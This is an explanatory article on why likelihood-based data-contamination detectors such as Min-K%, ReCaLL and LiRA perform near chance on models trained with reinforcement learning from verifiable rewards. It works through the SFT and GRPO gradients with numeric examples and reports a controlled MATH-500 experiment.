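# Why likelihood-based contamination detectors fail on models trained with verifiable rewards

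## What do contamination detectors measure?

Data contamination is the presence of test items in a model's training data. The term is used mostly for large language models, which developers train on very large collections of text and then test on benchmarks, fixed sets of problems with known answers. A contamination detector takes a finished model and a test item and estimates whether the item was in the training data.

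Most contamination detectors rely on the assumption that a model gives unusually high probability to text it was trained on. This assumption suits models that learn by imitating text. Developers now also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model writes its own answers and an automatic check rewards the correct ones. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the usual detectors perform close to chance at detecting problems used in RLVR.

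A benchmark score uses a few hundred problems to estimate how well a model does on all problems of that kind. The estimate is accurate only if the model would do as well on the problems left out, and training on the benchmark can make it too high. *Generalization or Memorization* (Dong, Jiang et al., 2024) trained CodeLlama, a programming model, on HumanEval, a public set of programming exercises, mixed with 50,000 samples of other code. As training went on, the model kept improving on HumanEval, but its score on similar exercises that had not leaked stalled and even fell. *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) measured the effect in a model with seven billion parameters. Adding half of each of six mathematics and science benchmarks, with worked solutions, to its training data raised its average score by 8.82 points compared with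 similar training without those problems.

Auditors usually test for contamination by examining the model, one item at a time, because outsiders can seldom search the training data for test items. Developers rarely disclose that data, as Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) point out in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*. A search for exact matches would also miss some leaks, since *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) distinguishes items that appear word for word from items that return as paraphrases or with an altered opening. For an item $x$ and a model $M$, the detector computes a score $s(x; M)$. If the score reaches a threshold, the detector declares $x$ a member, meaning that it was in the training data under test; otherwise $x$ is declared a non-member. Because a benchmark can leak in part, *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large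 Language Models* (2025) separates contamination of single instances from contamination of a whole dataset.

Privacy researchers had already studied this problem under the name "membership inference". *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a game. One player trains a model, then tosses a coin to decide whether to give the other player an item from the training set (a member) or a fresh item from the same source (a non-member). The second player has to say which it is. Both kinds of item must come from the same source because, if the members are older than the non-members or deal with other subjects, the second player can win by recognising the date or the subject, without learning anything about the training.

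### The stages of training

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It writes by repeatedly picking a token according to these probabilities.

In pretraining, the developer trains the model on a huge corpus of web pages, books and code, adjusting it to give a higher probability to each token that actually came next. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same rule to a much smaller set of prompts with example answers, but counts only the tokens in the answers. Both stages directly raise the probability of particular texts. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the developer supplies problems whose final answers a program can check, rather than texts to make more likely. The model writes several complete answers to each problem, called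 rollouts, and training favours rollouts like those that passed the check.

Exposure to a test item therefore means something different at each stage. Take the problem "How many positive whole numbers below 100 are multiples of 7?", with the answer 14. In pretraining, the model might process a web page that contains the question and perhaps a reply explaining that 7 × 14 = 98. In SFT, it gets the question with a worked solution and learns to reproduce that solution token by token. In RLVR, it gets only the question and trains on solutions it writes itself, which a program checks against the answer 14. Wang and colleagues likewise define SFT exposure as training on the question and a stronger model's response, and RLVR exposure as encountering the question and receiving rewards for the model's own responses. A benchmark may also include a written reference solution, but a reward for correct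 final answers doesn't use it.

One problem can enter at more than one stage, and a detector's score does not reveal which stage produced it.

### Loss, perplexity and entropy

Write a text as tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$. The model gives each token a probability $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, where $x_{<t}$ stands for everything before it. The log-likelihood of the text is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

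$$\mathrm{LL}(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The logarithm of a number below one is negative, so a log-likelihood nearer to zero means a more probable text. Longer texts have more negative terms and so lower totals. The loss, $L = -\mathrm{LL}(x)/N$, averages the terms to correct for length and reverses the sign. Perplexity, $e^{L}$, gives the same information on another scale.

Suppose a model is trained on the sentence "Tom has seven purple marbles", with one token per word. Training raises the token probabilities from the "before" values to the "after" values in the table below, which are invented for this example.

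| Token | Probability before | Logarithm | Probability after | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 0.10 | −2.303 | 0.20 | −1.609 |
| has | 0.50 | −0.693 | 0.80 | −0.223 |
| seven | 0.05 | −2.996 | 0.50 | −0.693 |
| purple | 0.01 | −4.605 | 0.30 | −1.204 |
| marbles | 0.40 | −0.916 | 0.70 | −0.357 |
| Sum | | −11.513 | | −4.086 |

Before training, the loss is 11.513 / 5 = 2.303 and the perplexity is $e^{2.303}$ = 10. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. After training, the loss is 0.817 and the perplexity is 2.26.

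Token entropy describes how spread out the model's probabilities are at one position:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{<t}) \log p(v \mid x_{<t})$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and 2.303 when ten tokens share it equally. Unlike loss, entropy does not depend on which token came next, so an auditor can compute it without knowing how the text continued.

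### What each detector assumes

The oldest method uses the loss as a membership score. Training lowers a model's loss on the examples it trains on, so a low loss suggests that an example was in the training data. But the loss also depends on how hard the text is to predict. A stock phrase gets a low loss whether or not it was in the training data, and a rare or technical passage can still have a high loss after training. Researchers built the other well-known detectors between 2021 and 2024, and most of these try to correct for differences in difficulty. They were designed for pretraining and SFT, except the earliest, which were designed for image classifiers.

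Min-K%, from Shi and colleagues, averages the log probabilities of the k% of tokens that the model finds least likely. They hypothesize that unseen text tends to contain a few outlier words with very low probability, and that text from the training data is less likely to contain them. They chose k = 20 after trying several values. In the five-token example, 20% is one token, so the score is −4.605 before training (for "purple") and −1.609 after it (for "Tom"). This rise of 3.0 is twice the rise in the average over all five tokens. However, *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that Min-K% still tends to flag unseen text made up of common words.

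Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, compare each token with its rivals at the same position. They start from the training objective. Maximum-likelihood training, the kind used in pretraining and SFT, tends to leave a training example at or near a local peak, so that changing one part of it lowers the probability. For text this suggests that the actual next token should beat most of the alternatives, even where its own probability is low. The score for one token is

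$$\frac{\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the probability-weighted mean log-probability over the vocabulary, which equals the negative of the token entropy, and $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation. The detector then averages the lowest k% of these scores. Zhang and colleagues give an example with a vocabulary of ten tokens and two positions where the actual token has probability 0.2. Min-K% cannot distinguish the two positions. To use invented numbers for the remaining probabilities, if the other nine tokens share 0.8 equally, the actual token is the most likely and scores +2.0. If one of the nine has 0.72 and the other eight have 0.01 each, the actual token scores −0.57. The method needs the probabilities of the whole vocabulary, which providers of closed models usually withhold. More importantly, its justification assumes that training maximised the likelihood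 of a given text.

ReCaLL measures a change in likelihood. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ReCaLL*, put a prefix $P$ in front of the text and compute

$$\mathrm{ReCaLL}(x) = \frac{\mathrm{LL}(x \mid P)}{\mathrm{LL}(x)}$$

The prefix consists of passages that the auditor knows to be non-members, for instance because they are newer than the model. Xie and colleagues found that such a prefix lowers the log-likelihood of members more than that of non-members. The log-likelihoods with and without the prefix are both negative, so a larger fall gives a larger ratio. A member that goes from −2.0 to −2.4 per token scores 1.2, while a non-member that goes from −3.0 to −3.15 scores 1.05. The proposed explanation is that unfamiliar context disturbs memorised predictions more than predictions that were already uncertain. *Detecting Training Data of Large Language Models via Expectation Maximization*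 (2024) objects that the original implementation drew its prefixes from the labelled non-members of the test set, which gave it information that rival methods lacked. Accuracy also varies considerably with the prefix.

CDD, a detector by Dong and colleagues, uses sampled answers and no probabilities, so it is not strictly likelihood-based. The auditor has the model answer the same problem many times at random, and once more with the most probable token at every step (the greedy answer). For each random answer, the auditor counts the edits (tokens inserted, deleted or replaced) needed to turn it into the greedy answer. The score, called peakedness, is the share of random answers that need few edits. Dong and colleagues set the limit at 5% of the length of the longest answer, and flag the item if peakedness exceeds 1%. CDD assumes that a model which has memorised an answer keeps repeating it,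 and the assumption can fail. *No Memorization, No Detection* (2026) reports that training all of a model's weights on leaked items gave an average peakedness of 0.34, against zero for clean items. After a lighter form of fine-tuning on leaked items, which adjusts only a small set of added weights, peakedness was zero for both leaked and clean items, so CDD missed the contamination.

LiRA, the Likelihood Ratio Attack of Carlini and colleagues, accounts for easy text most directly, by measuring the loss that other models assign to the same item. The auditor trains many "shadow" models on similar data, some with the item and some without it, and fits a bell curve to the losses in each group. The auditor then checks which curve makes the target model's loss more likely. A stock phrase has a low loss in both groups, so a low loss under the target model is not mistaken for evidence of contamination.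 *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) reports that LiRA needs dozens of shadow models trained under matched conditions, which is impractical for a large language model. Audits of language models therefore often use a simpler version under the same name. Wang and colleagues, for example, fit no curves and instead divide the average log-probability under the target model by the average log-probability under one public reference model.

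### From a ranking to an accusation

Researchers usually report a detector's performance as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.0. AUROC is convenient for comparing methods because it doesn't require choosing a threshold.

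However, a detector's measured performance depends heavily on the non-members used to test it. Shi and colleagues built a test set called WikiMIA, whose members are 394 Wikipedia event pages created before 2017 and whose non-members are 394 pages on events from 2023 onwards. On this set Min-K% averaged 0.72 and perplexity 0.67, and ReCaLL later reached about 0.90. But the two groups differ in date as well as in membership. On MIMIR, a benchmark whose members and non-members are chosen to be as similar as possible, Xie and colleagues' own averages for ReCaLL were between 0.53 and 0.57, depending on model size, and no rival averaged above 0.59. Audits of whole benchmarks have the same weakness. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) found that one method for testing entire datasets produced significant false positives when ordinary test splits served as the clean comparison.

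*Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) applied the full LiRA to a small pretrained language model with up to 256 reference models, and the AUROC never reached 0.7. Pretraining exposes a model to most texts only once, which leaves little for a detector to find. The older detectors were thus already unreliable on pretraining data, so a weak result on an RLVR model is not by itself evidence of a large drop in performance.

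Even a good AUROC is little evidence that any single verdict is correct. Judging a verdict requires the detector's true-positive rate (the share of members it flags) and false-positive rate (the share of non-members it flags) at a fixed threshold. Carlini and colleagues show how much these rates can differ from average performance. They used the loss to identify the training images of an image classifier, and 60% of the verdicts were right. Of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the method should have been most reliable, only 48% were members. When the threshold was set to allow a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the method identified no members. They also describe a hypothetical attack that identifies 0.1% of members with certainty and guesses about everything else. Its AUROC would be about 0.51, but it would be more useful than the loss-based method when a verdict has to be right.

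Somebody who accuses a developer of training on the test is in that position. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) treats the matter as one of evidence before a judge: the accuser must show that the method would very rarely accuse a developer falsely. How rare is rare enough depends on how many items leaked. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, use a formula for precision, the share of flagged items that really are members:

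$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \cdot \mathrm{TPR}}{p \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-p) \cdot \mathrm{FPR}}$$

Here $p$ is the proportion of members among the items tested, and TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test items leaked. A detector that flags 40% of members and 10% of non-members flags 40 items correctly and 90 wrongly, a precision of 31%. A stricter threshold that flags only 20 members, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, wrongly flags about one non-member and reaches 96% precision. Jebreel and colleagues call for a precision of at least 95%. LiRA's precision has also been overstated. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that it drops substantially when members are a minority and the model generalises well, though LiRA's scores still rank items usefully.

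The stricter measure is hard to apply to small benchmarks. AIME 2024, a popular mathematics competition set, has 30 problems. If half of them serve as members, as in the experiments of Wang and colleagues, one false alarm among the other 15 gives a false-positive rate of 6.7%. An experiment on AIME alone therefore cannot establish a rate near 0.1%.

### Which text to score

The likelihood formulas all take a text as input. For each test item, an auditor can use the problem statement, the reference solution, or an answer that the model generates when given the problem.

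For a pretrained model, the problem statement is a natural text to score, because pretraining computes the loss on every token. SFT computes it only on the answer, so when Dong and colleagues compared CDD with perplexity and Min-K%, they computed those two scores on the original answer, given the problem. Auditors often do not have that text, because many reasoning benchmarks supply only a final answer and developers do not release the step-by-step reasoning they trained on. Wang and colleagues therefore had the model write eight answers to each problem and averaged their scores. On a model with an SFT leak, they also compared which tokens to score. The loss gave an AUROC of 52% on the problem's tokens (close to chance), 66% on the problem and answer together, and 75% on the model's answers alone.

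RLVR further narrows the choice of text to score. The model trains on its own rollouts, which are generated during training and never published. A reference solution may exist, but the model was not trained to reproduce it. That leaves a fresh answer from the finished model, which Tao and colleagues score. They argue that reinforcement learning changes the distribution of responses, not the likelihood of the prompt, so they apply perplexity, Min-K%, Min-K%++ and ReCaLL to responses, although these methods were designed for existing text.

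The loss on an existing text measures how probable that text is under the model, but an answer sampled from the model is probable more or less by construction, so its loss mainly reflects how concentrated the model's output is. If the next token is drawn from the model's unaltered probabilities, the expected value of $-\log p$ at that position is exactly the token entropy $H_t$. Perplexity on the model's own answers is therefore close to a measurement of entropy. Min-K%++ is even less informative, because its score for a single token averages zero on such text whatever the problem, so any signal must come from the selection of the lowest-scoring tokens. Entropy may be low because the model trained on the problem, but also because the problem is easy or because training concentrated the model's answers to every problem, whether or not it was in the training data.

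## Why does SFT mark a known solution while RLVR does not?

SFT trains a model on a solution the developer supplies, while RLVR trains it on its own rollouts. The formulas for the two methods show how this difference affects the likelihood of the reference solution.

### The two objectives

Write $q$ for a problem, $y^*$ for its reference solution and $\pi_\theta(y \mid q)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to a complete answer $y$. The logarithm of this probability is the answer's log-likelihood. SFT minimises

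$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid q)$$

averaged over the problems and solutions in the dataset. It works in small steps, each of which moves the weights in the direction that improves the objective fastest. For one problem that direction is the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid q)$. A small step along it raises the log-likelihood of the reference solution, and with it the scores that loss, perplexity and Min-K% derive from the same token probabilities.

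RLVR maximises the expected reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\big[r(q, y)\big]$$

The reward $r$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over rollouts. The gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\big[A(q, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid q)\big]$$

The advantage $A$ is the reward minus the average reward for the problem. Subtracting the average leaves the expected gradient unchanged but makes the estimate from a limited number of rollouts less noisy. Training raises the log-probability of correct rollouts, which have a positive advantage, and lowers that of wrong rollouts, which have a negative one.

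The problem $q$ appears in both gradients only as a condition, to the right of the bar, so neither method trains the model to predict its wording. The reference solution does not appear in the RLVR gradient, and any two solutions that reach the right answer get the same reward, however different they are.

The SFT and RLVR formulas both contain the term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the widely used RLVR algorithm GRPO, describes several training methods with a single formula. The methods differ mainly in the source of the text and the coefficient that multiplies each token's gradient. SFT uses text from a fixed dataset and a coefficient that is always 1, while GRPO uses text from the current model and a coefficient that depends on the reward.

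RLVR therefore changes the likelihoods of rollouts at every step. The formulas support the conclusion that it contains no term that would create a contamination signal in the reference solution. This is narrower than the claim by Tao and colleagues that reinforcement learning "erases the very signals that traditional detectors rely on". The objectives alone do not settle whether RLVR also removes a signal that earlier training left there.

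The comparison becomes exact if SFT is itself written as reinforcement learning. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, show that the SFT gradient for one problem equals

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid q)}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid q)\right]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]$ acts as a reward given only for reproducing the reference solution word for word. Dividing by $\pi_\theta(y \mid q)$ compensates for how rarely the model would do so. If the model would write the reference solution once in 50 attempts, that match counts 50 times. This is only an interpretation of SFT, which doesn't sample answers in practice.

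Wu and colleagues consider the weight $1/\pi_\theta$ a defect because it produces very large gradients where the reference solution is improbable, and they propose a variant of SFT that cancels it. The same weight helps a detector because it makes SFT apply the full gradient to a solution, however improbable that solution was before training. Wu and colleagues found that ordinary SFT had shifted probabilities towards the training set across all tokens. RLVR has neither the weight nor the indicator. It rewards any correct answer, and a rare answer influences training only as often as the model samples it.

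### How GRPO scores a group of rollouts

GRPO samples a group of $G$ rollouts for each problem and compares their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

and it applies to every token of that rollout. Suppose that six of eight rollouts are correct. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct rollout has an advantage of 0.25 / 0.433 = 0.58, and each wrong one has −0.75 / 0.433 = −1.73. If only two of the eight were correct, the sizes would be reversed, at +1.73 for each correct rollout and −0.58 for each wrong one.

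The full objective in *DeepSeekMath* also includes clipping, which limits how far one update can move a token's probability, and a penalty for drifting from a frozen earlier copy of the model, but neither involves the reference solution.

For pass/fail rewards, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the exact size of the update, leaving clipping and the drift penalty aside. If $k$ of the $G$ rollouts are correct, the update from one problem is

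$$g = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

Here $\bar{s}_+$ is the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over the correct rollouts, and $\bar{s}_-$ is the average over the wrong ones. With eight rollouts, the multiplier is 0.50 when four are correct and 0.33 when only one is. It is zero when none or all are correct. The advantage formula then divides zero by zero, and *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that standard implementations set the advantages to zero. The problem therefore produces no reward gradient.

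A test item can therefore be in the RLVR training pool without affecting the model through the reward. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ and the $G$ rollouts in a group are independent, they are all correct or all incorrect with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For groups of eight, this probability is under 1% when $p$ is 0.5, but 66% when $p$ is 0.05. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured solve rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight would give no gradient. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) derives the same formula and reports that 85% of groups had no gradient at the worst point of training.

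Larger groups of rollouts are more likely to produce a gradient. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question, so a problem with a 5% solve rate would give no gradient only about 4% of the time. A model's solve rate also changes as it trains on other problems, so an item that has no effect on the first pass may have one later. Even so, RLVR is least likely to leave a trace of very easy and very hard test items. An experiment that counts every problem in the pool as a member may include some that never contributed to an update through the reward.

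### One problem with three solutions

A small example shows what the two gradients do to a reference solution that the model seldom writes. Suppose a problem has only three possible solutions: the reference solution, which is correct and has probability 0.02, another correct solution with probability 0.68, and a wrong one with probability 0.30. The model stores one number, called a logit, for each solution, and computes the probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding $g$ to a logit therefore multiplies that solution's probability by $e^g$, before all three probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

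Under SFT, the gradient on each logit is 1 minus the path's probability for the reference solution, and 0 minus the path's probability for the other two. This gives +0.98, −0.68 and −0.30. A step of size 1 adds these amounts to the logits:

- Reference: 0.02 × $e^{0.98}$ = 0.0533
- Other correct path: 0.68 × $e^{-0.68}$ = 0.3445
- Wrong path: 0.30 × $e^{-0.30}$ = 0.2222

The sum is 0.6200, so the reference solution now has probability 0.0533 / 0.6200 = 0.086, more than four times what it had before.

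Under RLVR, the expected reward is 0.02 + 0.68 = 0.70. Both correct paths have an advantage of 1 − 0.70 = 0.30, and the wrong path has 0 − 0.70 = −0.70. The exact gradient on each logit is the path's probability times its advantage: 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006, 0.68 × 0.30 = 0.204 and 0.30 × (−0.70) = −0.210. A step of size 1 gives:

- Reference: 0.02 × $e^{0.006}$ = 0.0201
- Other correct path: 0.68 × $e^{0.204}$ = 0.8339
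- Wrong path: 0.30 × $e^{-0.210}$ = 0.2432

The sum is 1.0972, and the reference solution ends at 0.0201 / 1.0972 = 0.018.

| Path | Before | SFT gradient | After SFT | RLVR gradient | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, correct | 0.02 | +0.980 | 0.086 | +0.006 | 0.018 |
| Other, correct | 0.68 | −0.680 | 0.556 | +0.204 | 0.760 |
| Wrong | 0.30 | −0.300 | 0.358 | −0.210 | 0.222 |

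The reference solution loses probability under RLVR although it is correct and has the same advantage as the other correct path. Its logit rises by only 0.006 because the model hardly ever samples it. The logit of the more common correct path rises far more, and the probabilities must add up to 1. If the update also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards (0.458), as GRPO does, the step is larger and the reference solution's probability falls to 0.016.

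SFT lowers the probability of the other correct path, so the total probability of a right answer falls from 0.70 to 0.64, while RLVR raises it to 0.78. RLVR can therefore make a model more likely to solve a problem but less likely to write the known solution.

Whether RLVR raises or lowers the likelihood of the reference solution depends on what the model already preferred. If the reference solution had been the path with probability 0.68, the same step would have raised its probability to 0.760. An auditor who knows only the finished model therefore cannot tell whether training on a problem would have made its reference solution more or less likely.

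Real reference solutions have probabilities far below 2%. A solution of 200 tokens with an average loss of 0.5 per token has a probability of $e^{-100}$, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so no training run would sample it word for word. RLVR can change its likelihood only indirectly, by training on other answers that share phrases and steps with it and by updating weights that the model uses for all problems. The three-path example leaves out these indirect effects, which matter in experiments.

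### How much a pass/fail reward can convey

The two objectives also differ in how much information reaches the model. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates this amount while explaining why reinforcement learning needs so few trainable weights. A pass/fail reward conveys at most one bit per rollout, and less if the outcome is predictable. It conveys 0.88 bits for a problem that the model solves 70% of the time, and zero for one that it always solves. Supervised training supplies information with every token. The article puts the loss of typical training text at about one bit per token and treats the total as an upper bound on what a model would need to memorise the text. By that estimate, one pass over a 300-token solution provides up to about 300 bits, while 32 rollouts provide at most 32 bits, even if they contain many thousands of tokens.

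The update from one rollout is the product of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid q)$ and the advantage. The model writes the rollout before the check runs, so the first factor contains no new information about which answers are correct. That information enters only through the advantage, which is a single number.

An experiment with LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains small added matrices, agrees with the estimate. Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 rollouts each, which gives at most 320,000 bits. The smallest version of LoRA, with about three million trainable weights, matched the accuracy of training the whole model. In supervised training on large datasets, small versions of LoRA fell behind once they ran out of capacity.

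Thinking Machines presents the figure as an upper bound that may apply only to policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO. The bound also concerns information about the reward, not about which problems the developer used. The first factor, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid q)$, depends on the problem, so the updates could still make a model behave differently on its training problems. The estimate helps explain why RLVR does not teach a model the wording of a reference solution, but it does not rule out other traces of a problem having been in the training data.

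### How far training moves the model

A model trained on its own answers also tends to stay closer to its starting point than one trained on supplied text. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measured the distance as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\left[\log \frac{\pi_0(y \mid q)}{\pi(y \mid q)}\right]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi$ is the trained one. The formula gives the average drop in log-likelihood, from $\pi_0$ to $\pi$, of the starting model's own answers. In the three-path example, this drop is 0.055 after the SFT step and 0.017 after the RLVR step.

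Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, once with SFT and once with GRPO. They left out GRPO's usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, so any closeness to that model would come from the training itself. At equal accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models kept more of their performance on unrelated tests.

Unlike SFT, GRPO trains on the model's own answers and also uses wrong ones. To find out which difference mattered, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four objectives on the science questions. One sampled answers from the model, discarded the wrong ones and trained on the rest with equal weight, which amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers. It behaved much like GRPO. Another, SimPO, used both correct and incorrect answers from outside the model, and it behaved like SFT. The two methods that used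 the model's own answers reached the same accuracy as the other two with a smaller KL divergence. The source of the answers therefore explains the result better than the use of wrong answers does.

Two further tests by Shenfeld and colleagues support this. When they applied SFT to answers written by a model that had already undergone reinforcement learning, the trade-off between learning and forgetting matched that of reinforcement learning. In a small image-classification task, where they could compute which correct labels were closest to the starting model's predictions, SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the general pattern by noting that SFT averages over outside text and must spread the model's probability to cover it, while reinforcement learning averages over what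 the model already writes.

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, with pass/fail rewards and under certain regularity conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the always-correct model nearest to the starting one. In the three-path example, that model gives the wrong path zero probability and rescales the other two, which puts the reference solution at 0.02 / 0.70 = 0.029. The single step computed above does not move exactly towards that model, because it widens the ratio between the two correct paths from 34 to 41, whereas the theorem's solution keeps it at 34. They differ because the proof treats training as a series of projections between sets of distributions, not as plain steps on logits. In the theorem's ideal case, the reference solution still stays below 3%, while repeated SFT would take it towards 100%.

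The loss on the reference solution can change a great deal even when the KL divergence is small. The divergence is an average over the starting model's own answers, so a text that the model would almost never write has almost no weight in it, and the reference solution is usually such a text.

### A controlled test on MATH-500

Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, compared the effects of SFT and RLVR on the same model and problems. They used the language model Qwen2-7B and MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems with written solutions. The 640 training prompts consisted of 64 MATH-500 problems, called members, and 576 other problems. They kept another 64 MATH-500 problems out of training as non-members. For both groups, they chose only problems that the model solved in some but not all of 32 attempts, so that members would be likely to produce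 a gradient.

For RLVR, Dai and colleagues used GRPO with 32 rollouts per problem. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer, plus 0.05 for an answer in the expected format. Each step used 64 problems, so ten steps made up one pass through the pool, and they could compare the model after 10 and 20 steps of RLVR with models after one and two passes of SFT. They stopped RLVR when the token entropy of the model's answers fell below half its initial value.

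They then computed the loss and Min-K% on the reference solutions. The intervals in the table are 95% confidence intervals for the change in AUROC.

| Model | Loss AUROC | Change from start | Min-K% AUROC | Change from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.491 | – | 0.492 | – |
| SFT, one pass | 0.661 | +0.170 (0.102 to 0.245) | 0.683 | +0.191 (0.109 to 0.273) |
| SFT, two passes | 0.908 | +0.417 (0.335 to 0.508) | 0.916 | +0.424 (0.337 to 0.522) |
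| RLVR, 10 steps | 0.493 | +0.002 (−0.008 to 0.013) | 0.490 | −0.002 (−0.013 to 0.008) |
| RLVR, 20 steps | 0.494 | +0.003 (−0.009 to 0.016) | 0.500 | +0.008 (−0.007 to 0.025) |

After two passes of SFT, both detectors separated members from non-members well, but after two passes of RLVR they still performed at about chance. With 64 members and 64 non-members, a single AUROC near 0.5 has an uncertainty of about ±0.1. The changes in AUROC are more precise because they compare the same items before and after training, and they rule out all but a very small increase in this RLVR run.

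RLVR made the reference solutions less likely even though the AUROC stayed flat. The members' loss on them rose by 0.24 nats after 10 steps and by 0.56 after 20, and the latter rise multiplies the perplexity by about 1.75. The loss of the non-members, which the model had never trained on, rose by the same amount to within 0.01 nats. SFT lowered the members' loss by 0.16 nats relative to that of the non-members. A likelihood-based detector needs such a difference between the two groups, and RLVR did not produce one. A plausible explanation, which the experiment does not test, is that RLVR strengthened the model's own way of writing solutions to all problems, at the expense of the style of the reference solutions.

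RLVR did affect the model's ability to solve the problems. Dai and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each of the 128 problems before and after training. Average accuracy rose from 0.141 to 0.170 on members and fell from 0.132 to 0.088 on non-members. The gap therefore grew from 0.009 to 0.082, with a 95% interval from 0.008 to 0.159. The lower end is close to zero, and more than half of the widening comes from the decline on non-members. This is evidence that membership can affect accuracy without affecting the likelihood of the reference solution, but it is much weaker than the evidence for the flat AUROC.

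### Decodable and used information

A detector based on output probabilities could miss information that the model holds internally. Dai and colleagues therefore looked inside the model as well. A language model processes text in layers, and after each layer it has a list of numbers for every position, called a representation. The researchers fed the reference solutions through the model and measured how well each representation predicted the next token, in two ways:

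- **Decodable information.** They trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the next token of the solution from the representation. The score is the amount by which the probe's loss is lower than that of a baseline that knows only how common each token is.
- **Used information.** They applied the model's own output layer directly to the representation and compared its loss with the same baseline. This measures how much of the information the model can turn into a prediction without the help of a probe.

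For both decodable and used information, subtracting the change in non-members during training from the change in members removes effects that training has on all problems alike. In the deep layers, SFT raised decodable information by 0.042 nats more for members than for non-members, and used information by 0.182 nats more. After RLVR, the differences were only 0.002 and 0.028 nats.

The overall changes were much larger. At the final layer, RLVR reduced used information about the reference solutions by 0.53 nats, compared with 0.13 for SFT. Decodable information in earlier layers fell by no more than about 0.03 nats. So RLVR mostly changed how the model turned its representations into predictions, and did so in nearly the same way for members and non-members. On these measures, the missing likelihood signal was not hidden in an earlier layer. But the measures cover only the next tokens of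 the reference solution, so they could miss other kinds of traces.

### How far the result reaches

Training raised average accuracy on the pool from 54.9% in the first pass to 71.8% in the second, and 59 of the 64 members had at least one group with a non-zero advantage. Some of those 59 may have contributed only through the format bonus, without teaching the model anything about solving the problem. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, so when every answer in a group is wrong, a difference in format alone gives advantages as large as a difference in correctness would.

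The test also covers only one model, one dataset and 20 training steps, with each member appearing twice. Commercial training can last far longer. According to Thinking Machines, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning, went through 10,400 steps. Dai and colleagues deliberately kept contamination light because they expect leaks to involve few items, but many more passes over the same problems might produce a difference that 20 steps did not. The matching is also incomplete because it equalises how often the model was trained on each problem but not the size of the updates, and 32 rollouts involve far more text than one reference solution.

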